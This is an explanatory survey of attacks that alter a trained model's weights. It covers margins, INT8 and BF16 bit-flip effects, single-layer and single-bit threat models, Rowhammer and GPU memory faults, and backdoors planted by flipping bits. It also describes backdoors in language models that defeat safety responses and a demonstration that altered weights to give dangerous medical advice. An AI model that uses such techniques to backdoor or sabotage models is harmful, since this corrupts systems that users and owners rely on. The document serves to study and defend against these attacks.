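# Attacks that alter a trained model's weights: single-layer and single-parameter threat models and how they are tested

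## How a trained model can be attacked through its weights

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. A parameter attack deliberately changes those numbers after training, without altering the inputs or the training data. The attacker may want to ruin the model's accuracy or make it misjudge one chosen input. Much of the research concerns attackers who are tightly restricted in what they can change. A single-layer attack may change any weights in one layer but nothing else, a single-parameter attack may change only one number, and a single-bit attack may change only one binary digit of one number.

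The effect of changing a single weight depends on what that weight does in the calculation and on how the computer stores it.

### Layers, scores and the margin

A mail filter might sort messages into spam, newsletters and personal mail using three features: the number of links, the number of exclamation marks, and whether the sender is in the address book (1 if so, 0 if not). For each class, the filter has three weights, one per feature, and a bias, which is a number it adds whatever the message contains.

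| Class | Links | Exclamation marks | Known sender | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Newsletter | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Personal | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

To score a class, the filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is the class's raw score, or logit, and the filter predicts the class with the largest logit. Suppose a spam message from an unknown sender has four links and two exclamation marks. Its spam score is 0.25 × 4 + 0.50 × 2 = 2.0. The newsletter score is 0.30 × 4 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 = 1.6, and the personal score is −0.5. The filter correctly predicts spam.

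How safely is it right? The usual measure is the margin, which Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, define as the logit of the true class minus the largest logit among the other classes:

$$\gamma = y_t - \max_{i \neq t} y_i$$

Here $y_t$ is the score of the true class $t$. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. For the spam message the margin is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4.

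An attacker can change how the model classifies this message by editing one weight by hand, the spam class's link weight. The message has four links, so lowering that weight by 0.1 lowers the spam score by 0.4. When the weight is 0.15, the spam and newsletter classes tie at 1.6. At 0.14, the spam score is 1.56 and the message goes through as a newsletter. The other eleven numbers in the table are unchanged.

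The change had to exceed the margin divided by the feature that the weight multiplies, which is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. The exclamation-mark weight would have needed a change of more than 0.2, because the message has only two exclamation marks. Setting the spam class's known-sender weight to a million would have had no effect on this message's classification, because that weight is multiplied by zero.

A deep network chains many such calculations together. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds biases and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

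$$z_l = \sigma(W_l z_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights, $b_l$ the biases, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The outputs $z_l$ are the layer's activations, and they serve as the features of the next layer. The last layer usually omits the non-linear function and produces the logits. So the mail filter is a last layer in miniature, except that in a real network the features reaching that layer are themselves the product of training. An image classifier has one logit per category. A language model has one per token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, chooses the next token on the basis of those scores, and then repeats the whole calculation.

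Real models are much larger than twelve numbers. VGG16, an image classifier examined in *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), has about 138 million parameters. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies language models with up to 80 billion.

Dividing the margin by the feature also doesn't give the weight change needed to flip a prediction when the weight is in an early layer of a deep network. Changing such a weight alters one activation, which the next layer mixes into many others, and so on to the logits. The effect may grow along the way, or it may vanish. If a ReLU unit's sum is negative both before and after the change, the unit outputs zero both times and later layers are unaffected.

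### Moving the boundary instead of the input

The spammer could also have evaded the filter by deleting both exclamation marks, which would have lowered the spam score to 1.0 but the newsletter score only to 1.4. This is an adversarial input, or evasion attack, the most familiar kind of attack on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes it as modifying the samples given to a deployed model so that they stay similar to the originals but get a different prediction.

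A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class, separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial input is one that has been changed enough to cross a fixed boundary. A parameter attack instead leaves the input unchanged and moves the boundary across it. Evans and Tanner illustrate this with a small network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They perturb the final-layer weights by increasing amounts while keeping one point fixed. At first the point's margin shrinks but its label stays the same. At a critical perturbation size, the margin reaches zero and the boundary runs through the point.

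The third route is data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that training produces bad weights. Our spammer might submit thousands of link-heavy messages labelled as newsletters and wait for the next training run. This could produce the same 0.14, but indirectly and with some effort. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) sets poisoning aside because it requires repeated retraining, whereas fault injection modifies the parameters directly.

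The official vocabulary only partly fits parameter attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" for attacks that directly modify a trained model to give it malicious functionality, which is close to what is meant here. But they place poisoning in the training stage, and many parameter attacks alter a model that has long been in use.

Ordinary fine-tuning also overwrites stored weights. The developer continues training the model on new examples, adjusting many weights to reduce the error on them, and can test the result before anyone relies on it. A parameter attacker usually changes few weights and picks them for their effect. The attacker makes these changes after the owner has tested the model, so the owner's tests did not cover the version that is now running.

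In practice, parameter attacks differ from adversarial inputs because they last. Hong and colleagues describe the normal arrangement, in which a service loads the trained parameters into memory and keeps them constant while it answers requests. A changed weight therefore takes part in every later calculation, whereas an adversarial input has to be crafted anew for each request. Lin and colleagues, for example, study bit flips that make a language model go on generating text long after it should have stopped, at the customer's expense. Because the flipped bits are in stored weights, one successful attack affects all subsequent queries without further action by the attacker.

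The same persistence makes side effects hard to avoid. With the link weight at 0.14, a message with five links and two exclamation marks also gets through, because its spam score falls from 2.25 to 1.70, below its newsletter score of 1.9. A message with two links and three exclamation marks is still caught, since its spam score falls only from 2.0 to 1.78, well above its newsletter score of 1.1. An attacker who wanted only one particular message to pass has let in others as well, and somebody may notice.

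The effect lasts until someone restores the weights. Reloading the model from disk is enough if the attacker altered only the copy in working memory, but if the attacker altered the file on disk, the owner needs a clean copy from somewhere else. Altered weights would also carry over from one experimental trial to the next, so Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, restore the original weights before each trial to ensure that every measurement reflects a single fault.

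### How a computer stores a weight

The attacks described so far let the attacker set the weight to any value. An attacker who works through hardware faults can generally only flip stored bits, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, so the values they can reach depend on the number format. *TFL* (2026), a study of bit flips in language models, lists FP32, FP16, BF16 and INT8 as the formats in common use. *BARE-AI* (2026) notes that these attacks can target bits in a computer's main memory (DRAM) or in the smaller, faster memory on the processor chip.

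INT8, the simplest format to follow, stores each weight as an eight-bit integer, which the model multiplies by a fixed step size to recover the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the integer 25 means 0.25, the spam filter's original link weight. In the usual encoding, two's complement, the seven lower bits represent 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the top bit, called the sign bit, represents −128. The integer 25 is 16 + 8 + 1, or 00011001. Flipping the sign bit gives 10011001, which is −128 + 25 = −103, so the weight changes from 0.25 to −1.03.

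This damages the filter far more than the careful change to 0.14. The spam score of the original message drops from 2.0 to −3.12. A message with four links from an unknown sender now needs fourteen exclamation marks, up from two, before the filter classifies it as spam.

Still, a single bit flip can change a weight by only a limited amount. In the scheme that Wang and colleagues use, the step size is the largest absolute weight in the matrix divided by 127. Flipping a sign bit moves a weight by 128 steps, so the largest change one flip can make is just over the size of the largest weight. For example, if the largest weight is 1.27 in size, the step is 0.01 and flipping a sign bit moves a weight by 1.28. One unusually large weight raises this limit for every weight in the matrix, because they all share the same step size.

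BF16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for machine learning, has no such modest ceiling. It works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent $e$, and seven hold a fraction, and for ordinary values the number is

$$\pm\, 1.\text{fraction} \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

The value 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 126, or 01111110 in binary. An attack that flips only the sign bit, one of the value's sixteen bits, changes it to −0.5. An attack that flips only the top exponent bit, which is worth 128, raises the field to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

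| Stored weight | Bit flipped | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 in INT8 | Lowest bit | 0.24 |
| 0.25 in INT8 | Bit worth 64 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 in INT8 | Sign bit | −1.03 |
| 0.5 in BF16 | Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |
| 0.5 in BF16 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 0.5 in BF16 | Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| 0.5 in BF16 | Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 in BF16 | Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

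The position of the bit matters so much because the bits do different jobs. In an integer, each bit is worth twice the one below it. In an exponent field the steps are far steeper: the lowest bit doubles or halves the weight, the next changes it by a factor of 4, the next by 16, then 256, and the top bit by a factor of 2¹²⁸. Direction matters as well. Turning an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight, and turning it from 1 to 0 shrinks it, which is why the second-highest exponent bit of 0.5 sends the weight almost to zero. For any weight smaller than 2 in size, the top exponent bit is 0. Trained weights are mostly well below that, so the most violent flip is available nearly everywhere. (Weights from 1 up to 2 are an odd case, where the same flip gives infinity or a code meaning "not a number".)

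FP32 has eight exponent bits, like BF16, and the same weakness. In an example from Hong and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.15625 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the corresponding flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still harmful but far smaller than the values around 10³⁸ possible in BF16 and FP32.

A larger weight change can make an attack less useful and easier to detect. Setting the filter's exclamation-mark weight to 1.7 × 10³⁸ makes it classify every message with an exclamation mark as spam, including mail from friends. Two exclamation marks push the score past the largest number that BF16 can hold. This doesn't help a spammer, though it might help a saboteur. *SBFA* (2025), which describes a single-bit attack on language models, warns that exponent flips can cause numerical errors at run time and that checking each layer's range of weights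 would easily expose them.

### The belief in graceful degradation

Researchers long expected networks to tolerate damage to their weights, because a network spreads its work over many units, most of them partly redundant. Early experimenters had also removed whole units from small networks without much loss of performance. Accuracy declined slowly as damage accumulated, a pattern researchers called graceful degradation. Pruning, a standard way to shrink a model by deleting weights, depends on it.

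Neural networks were also believed to tolerate faults in memory. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an image classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted as many as 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. Results like this suggested that an attacker would have trouble doing serious harm by corrupting parameters. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) still describes tolerance of fault attacks as the usual assumption, but then lists attacks that contradict it.

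Those experiments measured the average effect of random damage, so they don't show what an attacker could do by choosing which weights to change. Hong and colleagues raise this objection, noting that earlier work studied expected performance under cumulative changes, while an adversary wants the worst damage from the smallest change. Pruning is also weak evidence because setting a weight to zero removes at most that weight's own contribution, whereas flipping an exponent bit can add a contribution larger than everything else in the layer combined.

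Random bit flips usually do little harm, but they can occasionally ruin a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model stored in INT8, each randomly flipping about three bits in ten thousand. The study measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed near the normal range in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it passed 100, which the study counts as catastrophic, and the worst reached 6,442. Averages hide these failures, and an attacker deliberately searches for flips that cause them. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) ruined an image classifier with 13 chosen flips, while 100 random flips reduced its accuracy by less than 1%.

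*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) was the first work to treat such faults as a deliberate attack on a network. According to *DeepLaser* (2018), Liu, Wei and colleagues tested the attack only in software simulation, so it remained unclear whether anyone could carry it out on a physical device.

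## What the attacker can reach, know and want, and why to limit it to one layer or one parameter

Whether a model withstands a parameter attack depends on what the attacker can do, so every study begins by defining a threat model. The threat model specifies which copy of the weights the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows and wants, and how much the attacker may change.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

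Write $\theta$ for the full list of a model's weights and biases, $\Delta$ for the attacker's change to that list, and $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's output on input $x$. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\Delta \in S} \; A(\theta + \Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x;\theta+\Delta) = f(x;\theta) \;\text{ for every } x \in K$$

The allowed set $S$ contains every change the attacker may make. In a single-layer attack, $\Delta$ is zero outside one layer, and in a single-parameter attack it has only one non-zero entry. $S$ may also include a budget, a limit on the number or size of the changes. The objective $A$ is a score that rises as the attacker gets closer to the goal. $K$ is the set of inputs on which the model must behave as before, though a saboteur can leave it empty.

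The mail filter shows how much $K$ matters. Lowering the spam class's link weight to 0.14 let the four-link spam message through, but it also let through a message with five links. Suppose the spammer wants the filter to keep catching that five-link message, as well as the one with two links and three exclamation marks. No change to just one of the filter's twelve numbers can let the four-link message through and keep both of the others caught. Lowering a spam weight or the spam bias far enough to let the four-link message through always lets the five-link message through too, and so does raising a newsletter number. Raising one of the personal class's numbers far enough lets through one or the other of the two messages that should stay caught.

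The spammer can succeed by both raising the spam class's link weight from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowering its bias from 0 to −1.25.

| Message from an unknown sender | Spam score before | Spam score after | Newsletter score | Filter's new decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 links, 2 exclamation marks | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.60 | Newsletter |
| 5 links, 2 exclamation marks | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.90 | Spam |
| 2 links, 3 exclamation marks | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.10 | Spam |

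Published versions of the problem differ mainly in how strictly they treat $K$. *Fault Sneaking Attack* asks only that the protected images keep their labels. Evans and Tanner ask for more, namely that every score on the protected inputs stay exactly the same. They also turn the problem round, fixing the desired effect and looking for the smallest change that produces it. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, replace the strict condition with a penalty:

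$$\min_{\hat b} \; \lambda_1 L_1(\hat b) + \lambda_2 L_2(\hat b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_H(b, \hat b) \le k$$

Here $b$ is the string of stored bits that the attacker may change, such as those of the last layer, and $\hat b$ is the altered string. $L_1$ is small when the attack works, and $L_2$ is small when the model still classifies other examples correctly. The Hamming distance $d_H$ counts the flipped bits, so $k$ is the maximum number of flips. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much error on other examples the attacker will tolerate.

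These attacks usually do some collateral damage. When *Fault Sneaking Attack* changed the labels of chosen images, overall accuracy fell by 0.8% on handwritten digits and 1.0% on small photographs. The earlier method of Liu, Wei and colleagues lowered it by 3.86% and 2.35% under the same requirements. In the networks tested, only about ten chosen errors could be introduced at once.

### Access: the saved file or the running copy

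The attacker may be able to alter the model's file on disk or only the copy in memory. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, study an attacker who alters the file before anyone loads it. They note that the file may be stored in many places before it reaches the user, including cloud storage, container images and public model repositories.

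Most bit-flip research concerns the copy of the weights in memory. The usual attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the model and causes faults through Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows. *DeepHammer* (2020) assumes that the attacker has no special privileges, can read the weight file but not write to it, and faces an operating system that is sound and up to date. *BridgeHammer* (2026) also assumes an attacker who cannot modify the victim's application, but this attacker can observe the application's progress and briefly interrupt it.

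An attack on memory also leaves less evidence. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* that once the program unloads the model, the only trace left is the wrong predictions the attack caused.

### Knowledge: from everything to the architecture alone

Papers conventionally assume that the attacker knows a great deal about the model. *ObfusBFA* (2025), a defence against bit flips, assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights, gradients and training data, reasoning that many victims use popular open-source models. A gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as each weight changes, so it helps an attacker choose which weights to alter. *Fault Sneaking Attack* assumes the attacker knows all the weights and where they are stored in memory, but not the training or test data, which users of a system seldom have.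 It justifies assuming full knowledge of the weights as the most stringent standard for assessing a model.

Assuming that the attacker knows the model's weights is reasonable when the purpose is to test robustness. It's less persuasive as a description of an attack on a company that keeps its weights secret, so several studies assume an attacker who knows less.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, consider an attacker who can read and write the weights but has no example inputs and cannot run the model. The attacker has to choose targets from the weights alone, for example by looking for large weights in early layers.

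Wang and colleagues assume the attacker does not have the target's weights. The attacker studies a public language model, then flips a bit at the same position in a vision-language model built from it. Further training has changed the weight values but not their layout. One method picked 64 bits on Llama-2-7B, and each of them, flipped alone, cut the accuracy of the derived models by at least half. For models derived from Gemma-2-2B, no method found more than six such bits among the 64 it picked, so studying the public model helps the attacker much more against some models than others.

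An attacker may need to know only the model's architecture. *Invisible Hands* (2025) proposes an attack on language models that uses no weights, gradients or data. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on compressed models, which store most weights as small integers but keep a few numbers, such as biases, in wider formats. In the image classifier ResNet18, flipping one random bit among the wide numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one among the small integers typically had no effect. The attacker therefore only has to know where the wide numbers are and can flip any bit there.

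An attacker who knows less about the model needs more bit flips. Under ideal conditions for placing faults, the attack of Abumandour and colleagues reduced ten models to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, with a median of up to 24 flips in the successful runs. Its advantage over better-informed attacks is that it relies on the wide numbers, which stay in the same place when the owner fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning makes a list of target bits computed from exact weights out of date.

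The attacker may also know about the defence. *RADAR* (2021), which checks weights while the model runs, assumes an attacker who knows that the defence uses a checksum but doesn't have the secret key. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it may look strong just because nobody has tried to get round it.

### Aim: collapse, a chosen error or a backdoor

The crudest aim is general collapse, which makes the model useless on nearly everything. The objective $A$ is then the model's average error, and $K$ is empty. Galil and colleagues add that the attacker wants to use as few flips as possible.

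An attacker who wants one chosen error needs a different objective. For an input that should receive the target label $t$, *Fault Sneaking Attack* minimises

$$\max\left(\max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

where $z_j$ is the score of class $j$. This is the margin with its sign reversed, computed as though the attacker's label were the correct one. It is positive while some other class is ahead and reaches zero when the target class draws level, after which there is nothing to gain from pushing further.

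A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker wants the model to give every triggered image the target label and every ordinary image its usual label.

Bai and colleagues compared the last two aims on ResNet-18, an image classifier with eight-bit weights. Forcing one chosen image into a target class took 7.37 flips on average, always succeeded, and reduced accuracy on other images by 0.09%. The backdoor took 3.4 flips, worked on 95.63% of triggered images, and reduced accuracy by 0.05%. The more ambitious backdoor attack needed fewer flips, probably because the attacker also designs the trigger, so changes to the input help cause the misclassification. But the attacker must later get that trigger in front of the model, which is unnecessary when the aim is to have a single unmodified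 image misread.

### Reasons for a narrow attacker

Researchers confine the attacker to one layer, one parameter or one bit for several reasons, and some are better than others.

The most practical reason for the limit is the difficulty of flipping bits in physical memory. Bai and colleagues note that it takes time and produces unusual memory activity that a monitor might detect. Tol and colleagues calculated how quickly the difficulty grows with the number of bits the attacker must flip in one page of memory. In the memory they profiled, each page held 32,768 bits, of which about 34 could flip. If the attacker needs one particular bit position, roughly one page in a thousand is suitable, and a search of 32,768 pages almost certainly finds one. If the attacker needs two particular positions in the same page, about one page in a million is suitable, and the chance of finding one falls to 3%.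 For three positions, the chance is 0.003%.

This argument supports a limit of one flip per page, but a model occupies many pages. Tol and colleagues themselves flipped ten bits out of 2.2 million. Few, scattered changes are therefore easier to make on this hardware, but that doesn't justify assuming the attacker makes exactly one.

Fewer changes should also be harder to notice, although the size of each change matters too. One flipped exponent bit can visibly wreck a model, while users might not notice a thousand tiny adjustments. Galil and colleagues use "stealth" more narrowly to mean that the owner, who may well see the performance drop, will struggle to find the cause among millions of unchanged weights.

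Limiting the attack also makes experiments easier to interpret, because it's difficult to tell which weight did the damage when several change at once. In the mail filter, the new bias alone would release all three messages and the new link weight alone would release none, so the selective effect requires both. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem about bit selectors, the algorithms that rank a model's bits by the damage expected from flipping them. Earlier selectors chose bits to flip together, which left the effect of each bit unknown.

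The mathematics also becomes exact. If only one layer's matrix $W$ changes, the activations $z$ entering that layer stay fixed, and the layer's sum changes by $\Delta W z$, which is simply proportional to the change. If two successive layers change, then even without non-linear functions between them the network computes

$$(W_2 + \Delta W_2)(W_1 + \Delta W_1)x$$

and multiplying this out gives a term $\Delta W_2 \Delta W_1 x$, in which the two changes multiply each other. Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for the smallest change in one layer, provided that the later layers can be inverted near the point in question. For several layers at once they find no such formula.

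Finally, some attackers may in practice be able to change only part of a model. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, consider a language model that several parties train together, each holding a consecutive group of layers. They split a model of one billion parameters into four groups and gave the attacker the second group. The attacker saw only the activations passing through, not the users' text or the model's answers. Adding a trigger word to harmful requests nevertheless cut the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on about 60% of such requests.

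This is good evidence that controlling part of a model can be enough, but not that controlling one layer is, because the attacker controlled four layers and altered them repeatedly during training. A closer match might be the kind of deployment *Amulet* (2025) describes, in which some layers run inside a protected area of the processor and the rest stay exposed. There is little research on such cases, and Galil and colleagues list partial access as future work.

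### Carrying results over to stronger attackers

The narrow models fit inside one another. Flipping one bit changes one parameter, that parameter belongs to one layer, and the layer belongs to the model:

$$S_{\text{bit}} \subset S_{\text{parameter}} \subset S_{\text{layer}} \subset S_{\text{model}}$$

An attacker who is allowed additional changes can still make all the original ones, so the best available attack can only stay the same or improve. Evans and Tanner prove that the smallest sufficient change likewise cannot grow when more layers become available, because the attacker can leave the added layers unchanged.

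If flipping one bit ruins a model, an attacker who can change the whole layer containing that bit can ruin it too, so no separate test is needed. But a single-layer attack may still succeed when every single-parameter attack fails. In the mail filter, no change to just one of the twelve numbers meets the spammer's three demands. All twelve numbers are in one layer, though, so a single-layer attack can change two of them and meet all three demands.

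The argument holds only if everything else stays the same, including the budget. A single-layer attacker who may change each weight by at most 0.01 cannot reproduce a flipped exponent bit that changes a weight to 10³⁸. The single-bit attack is therefore not a special case of that single-layer attack, even though it changes only one weight.

The argument is also about which attacks exist, and a search method may miss them. Galil and colleagues give an example with the image classifier ShuffleNetV2. When their method looked for one sign bit to flip in the first ten layers, the flip it chose removed 93.9% of the model's accuracy. When it could choose from all layers, including those ten, it picked a large but unimportant weight, and the loss was only 0.13%. Unless a search covers every option, its failure is weak evidence even about the attacker it was meant to represent.

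If a proof shows that no change below a certain size anywhere in the model can alter a prediction, that guarantee also holds against an attacker who can change only one layer or one parameter.

### Why not replace the whole file?

The main objection to these threat models is that such a limited attacker seems unrealistic. Someone who can change one weight can presumably change all of them, and could replace the model with their own, so it is unclear why they would change only one.

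The objection is largely right for an attacker who can write to the file. Making only a small change doesn't help that attacker avoid the standard check, in which the owner compares the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its entire contents, with a trusted value. The comparison fails whether one bit has changed or all of them. A small change helps only if the owner skips the hash and just tests how the model behaves. The objection also applies to malicious software that has taken control of the operating system, which Galil and colleagues list as one possible route to the weights. For such attackers, the one-parameter limit is a tool for analysis.

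An attacker who relies on memory faults cannot replace the whole model. The attacker in *DeepHammer* cannot write to the model file, and can alter memory only where the chip is physically weak. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, cite a figure of 0.05% for the share of memory cells that are vulnerable, and the locations of these cells differ from chip to chip. They point out that two early backdoor attacks on a small image classifier needed 84 and 12 bit flips at exact positions, which real memory is very unlikely to allow.

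But the same evidence counts against the idealised single-bit attacker. Hammering a row tends to flip other weak cells as well as the intended one, and Roy and colleagues found that these extra flips can spoil a planned backdoor. Their method accounts for all of a page's expected flips from the start. Abumandour and colleagues avoid needing precision by accepting any flip within a chosen group of numbers. In simulated memory with only one flippable bit in a hundred million, three earlier attacks that needed exact bits never reduced a model to random guessing, while theirs did so in up to 84% of runs. An attacker who can flip exactly one bit anywhere only approximates a realistic memory attacker, who makes few changes but cannot choose them freely.

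A second answer to the objection is that the attacker may have to evade integrity checks. A check performed when the model loads cannot detect a later change in memory, which is why Duan and colleagues exclude such changes from the attacks their defence covers. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who exploits this gap by supplying the model. The attacker trains and releases a model that behaves normally but is so close to a malicious one that, on average, a single bit flip in the victim's memory converts it. Inspecting the released file reveals no malicious behaviour, because the model does not yet have any. If the attacker instead swapped in the malicious file later, its hash would not match the one the owner had approved.

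## How weights are changed in real systems

An attacker can change a model's weights by editing the stored file, by running code that edits the loaded copy, or by causing faults in the memory that holds that copy. The first two methods let the attacker write any value to any weight, while memory faults give much less control. A realistic limit on the attacker's changes therefore depends on which method the attacker uses.

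### Writing new values

The hard part of editing a model file is getting write access to it. In August 2026 the security company Oasis disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running AI agents more safely. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), one visit to a malicious website could give an attacker full control of the local model server behind a developer's agent. The attacker could then presumably make the server use a different model, though the flaw itself doesn't change any weights.

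Malicious code can change the copy in memory instead. Models often run inside Python programs that import modules from many outside authors, and an imported module generally has the same access to the loaded weights as the rest of the program. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a laboratory attack in which a malicious module rewrote a model's weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) to corrupt its answers. The module used rank-one model editing, which adds to one weight matrix $W$ the product of a column of numbers $u$ and a row of numbers $v^{\top}$:

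$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

The product has an entry for every weight in the matrix, so a single edit can change millions of weights. Here this counts as a single-layer attack, and a limit on flipped bits would not describe it. Stojaczyk and Tinoco, who work for a company that sells GPU monitoring, argue that security tools built to watch the main processor miss such edits.

In October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells security products for hardware and firmware, demonstrated an attack that changes a model's weights through the infrastructure the model runs on. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the work as a partnership with Nvidia, whose platform the researchers used. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the researchers altered weights remotely to raise the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also advised a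 patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

According to an Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), load-time checks leave a gap because a component with enough privileges can alter the copy in memory afterwards. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block such attacks.

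The two positions are compatible. Eclypsium assumes a component that can already write to the model's memory, and Nvidia's reply is about how to prevent that access. The demonstration is good evidence of what an attacker can do after such a compromise, but much weaker evidence of how hard the compromise is.

### Why Rowhammer flips some bits and not others

Rowhammer lets an attacker change memory without permission to write to it. DRAM, the usual kind of working memory, stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 computer memory. The cells sit in rows, and opening one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program opens a row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that the computer reads the wrong bit.

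Most cells withstand this. Roy and colleagues attribute the differences between cells to small manufacturing variations that affect how well each cell holds its charge. They tested three DDR4 memory modules and found cells that would flip in 7.1% of memory pages on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron module and 60.9% on the Samsung module. The weak cells differ widely even between identical chips from one manufacturer.

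Hammering drains charge from a memory cell, so a cell can often flip in only one direction. Cells that store a 1 as charge flip from 1 to 0, and cells that store a 0 as charge flip from 0 to 1. The direction matters for floating-point weights because the most damaging flip usually turns the top exponent bit from 0 to 1, which a cell that only flips from 1 to 0 can't do.

Unintended flips occur because a program disturbs whole rows. A row typically holds two pages, or 65,536 bits, and hammering can flip any weak cell in it whose current value allows a flip, so the attacker can't single out one of these cells. However, the outcome becomes predictable with sustained hammering. Roy and colleagues found that the number of flips varied widely at first but settled into a reproducible pattern by 500 refresh cycles.

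### Planning a backdoor around one chip

Roy and colleagues' attack, ROBBIN, relies on this predictability. It searches for a way to arrange the model in a particular chip's memory so that all the expected flips together create the backdoor, and it rejects arrangements that reduce clean accuracy too much.

Roy and colleagues ran the attack on real hardware against two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. On all three modules, the attack success rate was close to 90% and clean accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. With INT8 weights, the attack needed 70 to 86 bit flips for ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 for VGG-16.

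The success rate overstates the effect of the flips. The trigger was a patch covering about a tenth of the image, optimised to push the classifier towards the target class, and it often worked without any change to the weights. On the Micron module, the patch alone fooled the INT8 version of ResNet-20 on 62% of images and the FP32 version on 49%. The flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

OneFlip, a backdoor attack designed to need only one flipped bit, worked well against ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the module with the most, its success rate fell to 66.7% and clean accuracy to 64.2%. Against VGG-16, clean accuracy fell to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the module. These drops came from unintended flips, some of them in sign or exponent bits.

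To use ROBBIN, an attacker must know the model's weights, share a physical machine with it, and have mapped that machine's weak cells beforehand. Roy and colleagues consider ROBBIN most relevant to long-running services on fixed hardware, where an attacker can reuse one map for many attacks.

A malicious supplier could instead prepare the model for attack. In *RegionAlign*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) reorder a model's stored weights without changing their values, so that bits that are especially damaging to flip end up in one small region of memory. The reordered model behaves almost exactly as before. In the language model StableLM2-1.6B, one simulated flip in the chosen region raised perplexity from 11.53 to 68.29. With the original order, the most damaging flip the search found in the same region left perplexity near 11.5. This was one of the most favourable cases for the attacker,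 and in many regions reordering gave no advantage.

*RegionAlign* also reports a test in which hitting the chosen region was much harder. The researchers aimed electromagnetic pulses at the memory connection of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots. Only 12 of 2,500 attempts changed any stored weights. Each of those 12 changed between 8 and 112 weights at once, with flips in both directions, and none hit the chosen region.

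### Graphics memory

Large models mostly run on GPUs, which have their own memory. Earlier Rowhammer work on classifiers, such as Hong and colleagues (2019), targeted a computer's main memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, the Nvidia RTX A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory. They found only eight flips, six from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0.

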